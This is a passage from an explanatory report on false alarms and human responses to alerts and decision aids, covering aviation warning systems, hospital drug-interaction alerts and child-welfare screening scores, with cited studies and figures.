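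Pilots who fly low on purpose still get nuisance alerts because the terrain database has no information about their intentions. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that the FAA has warned pilots against switching off the audible alerts to avoid this nuisance. Pilots who do so and then lose track of their position in worsening weather may hear no warning before hitting the ground.

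### The alarm that managers switched off at Guam

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit Nimitz Hill in the early hours of 6 August 1997 while approaching Guam's airport through rain showers. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. The captain went below two of the minimum altitudes too early.

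The 747 carried an early GPWS. About 27 seconds before impact, the crew heard an automatic callout that they were 500 feet above the ground, then a callout that they had reached their minimum height, then a "sink rate" alert. The first officer said the descent rate of 1,400 feet per minute was "ok". About 7 seconds before impact, he called for the crew to abandon the approach, and the captain began to pull up too late and too gently. In simulations the FAA describes, TAWS would have given a first terrain caution about 60 seconds before impact and a continuous instruction to pull up from about 45 seconds.

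The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, concluded that the captain was tired, had briefed the approach badly and was preoccupied with whether the guidance beam was working. In its conclusions, published in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the NTSB also faulted the first officer and flight engineer for failing to challenge the captain. It did not blame the crew's slow response on earlier false alarms.

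False alarms mattered more for the warning system on the ground. The radar computer at Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts the controller by sight and sound when an aircraft is below a safe altitude or about to descend below it, so that the controller can radio the crew. According to the NTSB, the FAA installed the warning in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. It later approved software that blocked alerts within 54 nautical miles, as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings. The warning then covered only a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area, and the airport was well within the blocked area.

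The temporary fix took effect in February 1995 and was still in place at the time of the crash. During a 1995 inspection, the FAA recorded it only as an "informational" item, which required no action. A software update in 1996 kept the block, and the report of a second inspection, in April 1997, did not mention it. After the accident, the FAA could not explain the specific reasons for the change.

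The NTSB calculated that a working alarm would have gone off about 64 seconds before impact, long enough for the controller to warn the crew and for them to climb. It counted the FAA's decision to block the alarm as a contributing cause. It is less certain whether the controller would have reacted. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) explains that a separate alert appeared on another radar display 6 seconds before impact, but the controller had stopped monitoring the flight. Unlike that visual alert, though, the blocked alarm would also have made a sound.

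The FAA restored the Guam alarm 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts, and controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, blocking the alarm for two and a half years spared them roughly 16,000 false alarms, which would have taken about 45 hours to dismiss at ten seconds each. That seems like little work for a chance to prevent the crash, provided controllers would still have acted on the one true alarm.

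### What controllers do with false alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested whether they do, using a different alarm, the conflict alert, which warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The researchers took aircraft tracks and alert records surrounding 495 alerts from centres that handle en route traffic, sorted the alerts into true and false, and examined what the controllers did and when.

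Of the alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers should not act on alerts that need no action, so the extra non-responses are consistent with good judgement. If the study had counted only responses, it would have appeared to confirm the cry-wolf effect.

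Controllers also often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. They had already seen the conflict on their own radar, so they learned little from a true alert. They depended more on the system when the geometry of the two paths made a conflict hard to visualise. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alerting software needed no substantial change, except perhaps to give more help in those cases.

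More than half of these alerts were true, so the result may not apply to systems with a much higher share of false alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, by Diack, Blundell and Li, examines one such system in West African upper airspace. Over 11 months in 2023 it issued 315 conflict alerts, and three experienced controllers who reviewed them judged 313 (99.4%) to be false. In 229 cases, the system failed to match a single aircraft's radar track with the position the aircraft broadcast, so it treated the two tracks as two aircraft in the same place. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft.

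Of 26 controllers who answered a survey there, 19 said they examined a false alert before acknowledging it. The other 7 said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen of the 26 said false alerts increased their workload, and 10 said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. No accident or serious incident followed, but there were only two valid alerts in 11 months, too few to show whether the controllers who inhibited alerts would have missed a real conflict. Other alerts in the same system worked accurately and gave earlier notice of conflicts, which may be why controllers could safely dismiss this one.

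### When the cry-wolf effect appears in experiments

Laboratory studies often do find the effect. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who carried out a simulated quality-control task with the help of an alarm while doing other tasks. Different groups had alarms with positive predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which the researchers set by changing how common the faults were.

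In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The second experiment let participants check the underlying data, although this took time away from another task, and the effect became much smaller. It stayed small in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. Adding another task in the fourth experiment changed the result. Manzey and colleagues had predicted that busier people would check less and, when most alarms were false, ignore more of them outright.

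These results help reconcile the laboratory findings with those from air traffic control. In the 2009 study, 55% of the controllers' alerts were true, close to the level at which participants without a way to check began to ignore many alarms. But the controllers could check alerts against the aircraft on their screens. The comparison is rough because controllers are trained professionals responsible for lives, while the first experiment used students who could earn a bonus of up to €8.

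There is no single predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) below which people stop responding. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, described by Manzey and colleagues, participants mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and clearly shifted to slow responses at 25%. In other studies, many participants used probability matching, responding to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so their compliance fell gradually as alarms became less accurate.

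Lower compliance can also accompany better performance. In the cockpit experiments mentioned earlier, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task, similar to keeping an aircraft steady, while new traffic appeared on a small display every 10 seconds. With the lower of the two alert thresholds, which produced more false alarms, pilots complied less with the alerts but identified conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. One likely reason is that they could trust that no alert meant no conflict, and so spent less time watching the traffic display. The two thresholds were tested in separate experiments, the first with only 12 pilots, and real conflicts were far more common than in normal flying.

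Both alerts classified 75% of the aircraft correctly. Wickens and Colcombe cite research, including work by Wickens and Dixon from 2007, that puts the minimum accuracy of a useful aid at about this level. Below it, people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. An unreliable alert can therefore lead to too much trust as well as too little.

On this evidence, false alarms are most likely to reduce responses to true ones when most alarms are false and people have no independent way to check them. A heavy workload may have a similar effect by leaving people no time to check. When people have good information of their own and time to use it, false alarms mainly take up their attention. Neither kind of study measures the risk at Guam, where managers removed the alarm before a controller could hear it.

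### Rules for cockpit alerts

Aviation regulators treat false alarms as a design fault to reduce, and they also regulate which alerts get a crew's attention first. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the US rule for large aircraft in force since January 2011, sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and act on it.

| Category | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour |
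|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example as a light with a sound or vibration. Designers must limit the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts, so that the colours keep their meaning. The categories rank urgency, not certainty, so a red warning can still be false. Wickens and Colcombe tried an alert with a middle level for uncertain conflicts and found no overall benefit over a simple on-off alert.

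The FAA guidance document *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) describes one accepted way to meet the rule. Conditions the crew doesn't need to know about should produce no alert. When several alerts are due at once, the most urgent should come first, and normally only one should sound at a time. If the aircraft is about to hit terrain while an engine is on fire, the terrain warning should interrupt the fire warning, which can repeat afterwards if the fire is still burning. Time-critical warnings, such as those for terrain and wind shear, each need their own voice message or tone so that pilots know what is wrong without looking elsewhere.

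The guidance also covers alerts that would do more harm than good. A minor fault message late in the take-off run might lead a crew to brake when it is safer to continue, so the system can hold back some alerts during take-off or landing. If one failure causes others, the system can combine their alerts into one. Manufacturers should document tests showing that delaying or blocking an alert does not reduce safety.

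Crews must be able to silence the sound or vibration of an alert if the alerting system has failed and is interfering with safe flight. The control must not be so easy to reach that pilots use it by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off. This rule applies to aircraft but not to radar rooms. At Guam, the block on alerts stayed in place through two inspections and a software update, and no one had to justify it again.

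The rule sets no maximum rate of false alarms. It requires designers to "minimize" their effects, and the guidance warns that frequent false alerts may lead a crew to ignore a real one. The FAA says the guidance draws on its own and the industry's experience certifying aircraft. That experience is a reasonable basis for design, but it doesn't measure how much each provision improves pilots' decisions.

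### After the 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the airflow, which would mean the aircraft was about to stall. The reading set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column loudly. It also activated MCAS, an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crews had to counter MCAS while the false stall warning continued.

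Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes two remedies for false alerts. Software now checks in five situations whether each of the two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors is working properly. Just after take-off, for example, the reading should rise briefly and then fall to near zero as the aircraft gains speed. If a sensor fails a check, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and displays "AOA FAIL" with the side affected. If a false reading still gets through, the pilots can pull a switch to stop the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had demanded such a switch in 2020 because the shaker's noise and vibration made it harder to fly safely.

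Congress went further in a 2020 law by setting a new standard for cockpit alerting in future airliners. In December 2022 it waived the deadline for two MAX models that the FAA had not yet approved, the 737-7 and 737-10. The waiver let them keep alerting systems that Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes as antiquated. In return, Congress required every MAX to have the sensor checks and the switch, or equivalents, at Boeing's expense.

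The deadlines depended on approval of the 737-10 (FAA, *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes*, 2025). The FAA approved it on 20 October 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). From October 2027 a newly built MAX will need both features to receive its airworthiness certificate, and from October 2029 airlines may not fly a MAX without them.

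Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for failures of this sensor, and concluded that the new checks would have caught every one. That is good evidence that the checks are unlikely to miss a failure, at least of a kind that has already occurred. Boeing's account gives no figure for how often the checks would reject a working sensor.

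## Medication alerts that clinicians dismiss

When a clinician orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of possible harm. Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings. They usually have other information about the case, just as air traffic controllers can check a conflict alert against their own radar. A dismissal may therefore reflect sound judgement or mere habit. Patients' charts record what happened next, so experts can later judge individual overrides.

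### How an order becomes an alert

The software checks the patient's electronic record against a database of rules. An alert appears when something in the record matches a rule, as *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024) explains. A dose rule compares the amount ordered with a permitted range. An interaction rule flags listed pairs of drugs among the patient's current orders. Other rules flag duplicate drugs, recorded allergies, or conditions such as poor kidney function that make a drug or dose unsafe.

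Allergy rules cover much more than the drug named in the record. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe the system at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. It gives an alert if the patient is allergic to the drug ordered or to another drug in the same class, such as morphine when the order is for codeine. It also links some drugs from different classes that might cause a similar reaction. Only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts in 2023 were exact matches.

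*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive alerts, which need no response, from interruptive alerts, which halt the clinician's work until the clinician responds. With many interruptive alerts, the clinician must give a reason before the order can go ahead, while a hard stop blocks the order altogether.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of all three, called reminders, warnings and mandatory alerts, at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. After a reminder, the doctor can issue the prescription unchanged. After a warning, the doctor must revise it or write down a reason. If a pharmacist is online, they receive the reason, but the prescription goes through if they don't answer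 within 30 seconds. After a mandatory alert, the doctor must revise the prescription.

In 2024 the system flagged 123,914 prescriptions. Doctors withdrew or changed 1% of those that triggered a reminder, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 97% of those that triggered a mandatory alert. The three levels cover different kinds of fault, so the type of display explains only part of the difference in response.

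### Why a good clinician might override nearly everything

Override rates were already high in 2006, when van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found rates from 49% to 96%. Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts at the Birmingham hospital in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. At another large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 interaction alerts that the software classed as "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* (2024) puts the override rate for interaction alerts in intensive care at about 90%.

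In hospitals, the cry-wolf effect is called alert fatigue. A high override rate may be a sign of it, but could also come from clinicians who read every alert carefully. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that only 5.8% of 1,799 alerts at a German hospital were both correct and relevant to the patient. A clinician who judged all the alerts correctly would have overridden 94% of them. By the break-even rule, changing the prescription after every alert would be worthwhile only if missing a real problem did more than 16 times as much harm as a needless change.

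Some of the irrelevant alerts have simple causes. Nearly half of the "very severe" alerts at the teaching hospital concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and did not use the patient's own measurements, such as heart tracings. Intensive care doctors at a Boston hospital had a similar problem when they switched patients from one blood thinner to another, because the software still counted the first drug as active even though they were stopping it as they ordered the second.

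### What experts found when they judged the overrides

Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017 in six of the Boston hospital's intensive care units, using criteria set in advance. The criteria included whether the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction and whether the drug was meant only to keep a dying patient comfortable. The pharmacists agreed 92% of the time and concluded that 81.6% of the overrides were appropriate.

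Other reviewers, who did not know these verdicts, looked for injuries the drugs might have caused. They found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, and the gap remained after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. Overrides that were inappropriate by the pharmacists' criteria therefore seem to have been riskier. The evidence that the drugs caused the injuries is weaker, because 52 of the 56 injuries could have had another cause.

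At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of medication alerts over three years. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but that share varied widely by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitute from the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Change because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
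| Change because of kidney function | 2.2% |

The pattern was similar in outpatient clinics, where reviewers judged 53% of 600 sampled overrides appropriate. The share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for kidney alerts.

By the teaching hospital's figures, clinicians rightly overrode about 44 of every 100 alerts, wrongly overrode 29 and accepted 27. Even a perfect prescriber would have had to override at least 44. The reviewers did not judge the accepted alerts, so their results can't show how often clinicians made an error of commission by changing a sound prescription in response to an alert.

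Even the clinicians who override alerts most often usually appear to have good reason, which suggests that carelessness is not the main cause of high override rates. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined eight overrides by each of the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, and found that 68.2% of the 496 overrides were appropriate. In Shanghai, pharmacists reviewed the reasons doctors gave for keeping flagged prescriptions and approved them in 80% of 1,089 decisions, although they had only 30 seconds for each.

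In Boston, the choice of software strongly affected how many unnecessary kidney alerts doctors received. The hospital's own system had kidney rules tailored to be as specific as possible. In 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system without that tailoring, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the intensive care study were for electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had not flagged. Most of these alerts were clinically insignificant, and doctors were right to override those.

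### Judgement or habit

A clinician can override an alert appropriately without having considered it. Where 94% of alerts are irrelevant, a clinician who dismisses all of them unread will be right 94% of the time. Researchers can look for habitual overrides by checking whether the override rate changes with the patient's circumstances.

Clinicians at the Birmingham hospital overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts when the patient had received the drug there before, and 98.8% when there was no record of this. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% when it was not. Many of the alerts in every group may have been irrelevant, but such similar rates suggest that these details made little difference to clinicians' decisions.

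The most common reason clinicians gave, chosen for 42.8% of overrides, began "Interaction noted", even though the alerts were about allergies. Doctors told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expected an alert and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. Asking for a reason can therefore slow clinicians down without recording why they overrode the alert.

Clinicians' responses varied more when alerts were more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before and 4% for the rest. It was also lower for the slowest metabolisers than for the intermediate group. Clinicians were evidently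 taking the patient into account, though the figures don't show whether their decisions were right.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert can also be informative. When primary care doctors overrode advice to prescribe a blood pressure drug for patients with kidney disease, they most often said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) takes these responses as evidence that the doctors had read the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait.

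### Ranking alerts by severity

One remedy is to present alerts differently according to how dangerous the drug interaction is, much as cockpits separate warnings from cautions. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One hospital sorted its alerts into tiers and made the most severe ones hard stops, while the other showed all alerts the same way.

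Paterno and colleagues analysed 71,350 drug-interaction alerts from a year beginning in February 2004. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that tiered them by severity and 10% at the hospital that did not. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% and 34%. The 100% rate is weak evidence of clinicians' judgement, because the tiered hospital made these alerts hard stops, which clinicians could not override. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and clinicians also accepted 29% of these with tiers and 10% without.

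The study compared existing records from two hospitals and was not a randomised trial, so differences in staff or patients may account for part of the gap. It also measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, not whether the accepted alerts were right. Still, without tiers, clinicians overrode about two-thirds of alerts about the most dangerous interactions, which suggests that presenting every alert alike made the serious ones easier to miss.

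### The hard stop that worked too well

In August 2006, researchers began a randomised trial of a near hard stop alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert was meant to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination can cause severe bleeding, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the new alert or standard practice, and counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

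The near hard stop succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under standard practice. But some patients needed both drugs, and two received the antibiotic late and two received warfarin late. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days. The university's review board ended the trial after six months. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four patients was harmed.

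At the success rate of standard practice, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the near hard stop prevented roughly 85 more reorders. One treatment was delayed for every 21 of these. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many serious bleeds it prevented, but the trial mainly measured what clinicians ordered. A hard stop blocks justified overrides as well as mistaken ones, so it suits orders that almost no patient could need, whereas some patients did need this drug combination despite its danger.

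### Removing and filtering alerts

Hospitals can also show fewer alerts. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that removed two types after surveying its physicians. One type warned that the hospital would receive less money if a prescription listed too many drugs, and the other only noted that a drug was powerful.

Alerts about real clinical risks are harder to remove. Van der Sijs and colleagues, in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), found that switching off interaction alerts across a whole hospital was problematic because doctors differ in their drug knowledge and departments differ in how closely they monitor patients. An alert that a specialist doesn't need, because they check blood levels every day, may be the only warning a doctor on another ward gets.

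Software could instead use the patient's own history. At the Birmingham hospital, 70% of allergy alerts were for a drug the patient had already received there, and 52% were for a drug given after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that between half and 70% of the alerts could be eliminated. They acknowledge that clinicians may have given the earlier doses after automatically dismissing an alert. A record that a patient received a drug also doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it.

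Machine-learning filters trained on past overrides have a similar problem. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* (2024) cites a model that predicted which alerts physicians would override with 91–96% accuracy. High accuracy is easy to achieve where clinicians override nearly every alert. At the Birmingham hospital, a program that always predicted an override would have been right 98.9% of the time. If clinicians have dismissed important alerts out of habit, a model trained on their choices will learn to hide those alerts.

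Other systems look for unusual prescriptions without copying clinicians' overrides. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses one made by MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that it gave about a hundredth as many alerts as the hospital's older rules, and that these alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The eightfold figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, the new system prompted only about a twelfth as many changes in total, and its value depends on whether the lost changes mattered. A separate study in Boston estimated the harm the system prevented but did not measure it directly. An experimental allergy checker called HELIOT also gave more precise alerts than conventional rules, according to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026), but its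 developers tested it on synthetic patients.

Few researchers have measured whether alerts of any kind affect patients' health. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 found better prescribing, but 84% did not report patient outcomes. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Interaction alerts improved prescribing in just 5 of the 10 studies in which their effect could be isolated.

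The strongest test of showing fewer alerts is *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. A national panel of doctors and pharmacists decided which drug combinations were dangerous enough to need an alert in these units, and the researchers turned off alerts for the rest. The units switched to the smaller set of alerts one after another, in random order, so the researchers could compare patients before and after each switch.

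In a trial of nine intensive care units with 9,887 patients, high-risk drug combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12%. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports that staff also monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. Only five of the units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four gained a short list of alerts, so the 12% reduction combines the effects of removing poor alerts and introducing good ones.

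## Risk scores for child-protection referrals

Doctors often dismiss a drug alert because they know something about the patient that the software does not use. Social workers who screen reports of child abuse and neglect have such information in almost every case. In several US counties, they see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A statistical model calculates the score from old administrative records and does not use the contents of the report the workers are discussing.

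The workers decide whether to investigate each report, known as a referral. If they "screen in" a referral, an investigator visits the family. If they "screen out" the referral, the agency takes no further action or offers voluntary help. US agencies handle about four million referrals a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2026). In California from 2014 to 2019, most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had already appeared in a referral that nobody investigated. But investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and about 37% of American children go through one before adulthood.

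### What goes into the score

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at Auckland University of Technology's Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA) developed the tool that Grimon and Mills tested in a large Colorado county. They had earlier built the better-known tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Colorado model estimates the probability that the agency will place a child in foster care within two years, and the software converts this probability into one of 20 bands. The model uses several hundred facts about the child and household, but not race. Most of its predictive power comes from the child's and household's past contact with child protection. The developers fitted it to about 500,000 records of children referred between 2010 and 2014.

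In the trial county, children with a score of 1 had a less than 0.5% chance of removal, compared with 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model ranks a child who was later removed above one who was not about 76% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, somewhat below the 1.3 and 1.4 of the experimental cockpit alerts.

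The text of a new referral never reaches the servers that calculate the score, so the model cannot use it. Grimon and Mills point out that a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse will get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. They add that a child with a long history will get a high score even if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

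Information from the caller can easily outweigh the family's record. Suppose a child has a score of 15, which corresponds to a 14% chance of removal, and the caller describes something five times as common among children who are later removed as among those who are not. If that ratio holds whatever the family's history, the chance of removal rises to about 45%. If the caller instead describes something a fifth as common, the chance falls to about 3%.

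Workers can depart from the score on these grounds without thinking the model is wrong, but they have to know which facts it already includes. A worker who sees a high score and gives extra weight to the family's long history, which the score already reflects, counts that history twice.

### The data fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The first version used a placement model, which predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and a model that predicted whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral. If the placement model gave a score of 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label.

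Supervisors could override this label if they documented their reasons. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report that 29.3% of children in referrals where staff had discretion scored high enough to receive the label, and that supervisors screened out 21% of these children. De-Arteaga and colleagues put that figure at 34%, but the two studies cover different periods and use different versions of the scores.

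A fault in the live system made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model would have given with correct data. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could still look up the correct records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later. Most were the same or close. The rest let the researchers test whether staff would follow a wrong score about a real child, an experiment they could not ethically have set up on purpose.

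| Referrals | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| All with the mandatory label | 66% |
| With the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, compared with 34% of all labels. They did better at catching scores that were too low. When a child should have had the mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to screen in the referral regardless of the score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions support these choices. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

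A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the model's intended output, which may itself be a poor guide to the child's safety. Staff also may not have noticed any errors, since someone who ignored the score and read the file would produce much the same pattern. But staff did give the score some weight. Before the tool arrived, they screened in 58% of the children who would have qualified for the label. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

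Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, repeated the test on 14,475 referrals, adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the supervisor and the month. Among referrals with the same displayed score, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in those whose score was too low than those whose score was correct, and about 4 points less likely to screen in those whose score was too high. These effects are in the same direction as the raw gap of almost 30 points, but much smaller. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly.

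De-Arteaga and colleagues had wondered whether staff could catch these errors only because they had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear sign of this. For referrals without the mandatory label, an understated score was associated with a screen-in rate 14 percentage points higher among staff who were there before the tool, and 15 points higher among regular staff who started later. The newer staff followed the score a little more closely, though. Each extra point of score raised their chance of screening in a referral by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the older staff.

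### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues used Allegheny's records and the corrected scores to estimate what would have happened if the county had screened in every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
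| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The county has never used the score alone to make decisions and says it will not, so the gap for the score alone is hypothetical. Its size also depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 15 gives one of the widest gaps. But at every cut-off from 10 to 20, the gap was smaller when staff used the tool than with the score alone.

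Staff went against the score to screen out 22.3% of all Black children and, by the published totals, to screen in about 13%. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and about 19.5%. These decisions therefore lowered the screen-in rate for Black children by 9 percentage points and raised it for white children by 2.

To find out why, the researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021. Most of the reasons concerned facts missing from the score. One caseworker wanted to screen out a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so a visit would achieve nothing. Another wanted to override a low-risk label because a mother had been reported twice for allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed medicine. Staff also complained that a family could get a high score again right after an investigation found nothing wrong.

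Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Black families in the county have more of this contact on average, so correcting the scores would narrow the racial gap even if staff ignored race. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Some staff did consider race, because they believed people report Black families too readily.

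A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that children in one group may face more danger, and the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict. The data fault also complicates comparisons by race. Cheng and Chouldechova found that displayed scores were more often too high for white children than for Black children. After accounting for the fault, they found no significant link between race and the decision to screen in.

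### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills measured what happened to the children. Their randomized trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The team could see the score for roughly half of the families. The trial randomized by household, so a family kept the same status if someone reported it again.

Teams of about five met each weekday morning. One member read the allegation aloud, another (usually the supervisor) looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed. Nobody had to use the tool, but the notes include a score for at least 73% of the discussions where one was available.

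The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the referral. Injury admissions were 21% lower when the team had access to the score, a fall of 0.034 from an average of 0.166 per child. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. An index combining injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but the researchers had named only the six components in advance, not the index.

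The clearest difference was among the worst-affected children. Access to the score cut the share of children in the top 1% of the index from about 1.5% to 0.6%. This comparison was not in the original plan either. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in removals or repeat referrals, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

Teams seem to have made better choices with the tool, but not by following its score. They screened in about 30% of referrals with or without the tool, and hardly any more often when the score was high. Investigators recorded injuries in about 11% of the children screened in with the tool, compared with 6% without it, and the children screened out with the tool later had less hospital-recorded harm.

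Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time for the new allegation. With the score available, the notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes. Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. This explanation fits the results, but the trial did not test it separately, and any prompt to think about the family's history might have worked just as well.

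Teams chose not to investigate most referrals with high scores, both before and after they could see the scores. If a high score counts as a recommendation to investigate, they usually rejected it. Their decisions still improved once they could see the scores, because they used them as background and also considered the call.

### What following the score alone might have done

The trial had no group in which the score decided which children to screen in, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had screened in the 30% of children with the highest scores. They split the children whose teams had not seen a score into four groups.

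| Workers' actual decision | Decision by score alone | Harm assumed under the score |
|---|---|---|
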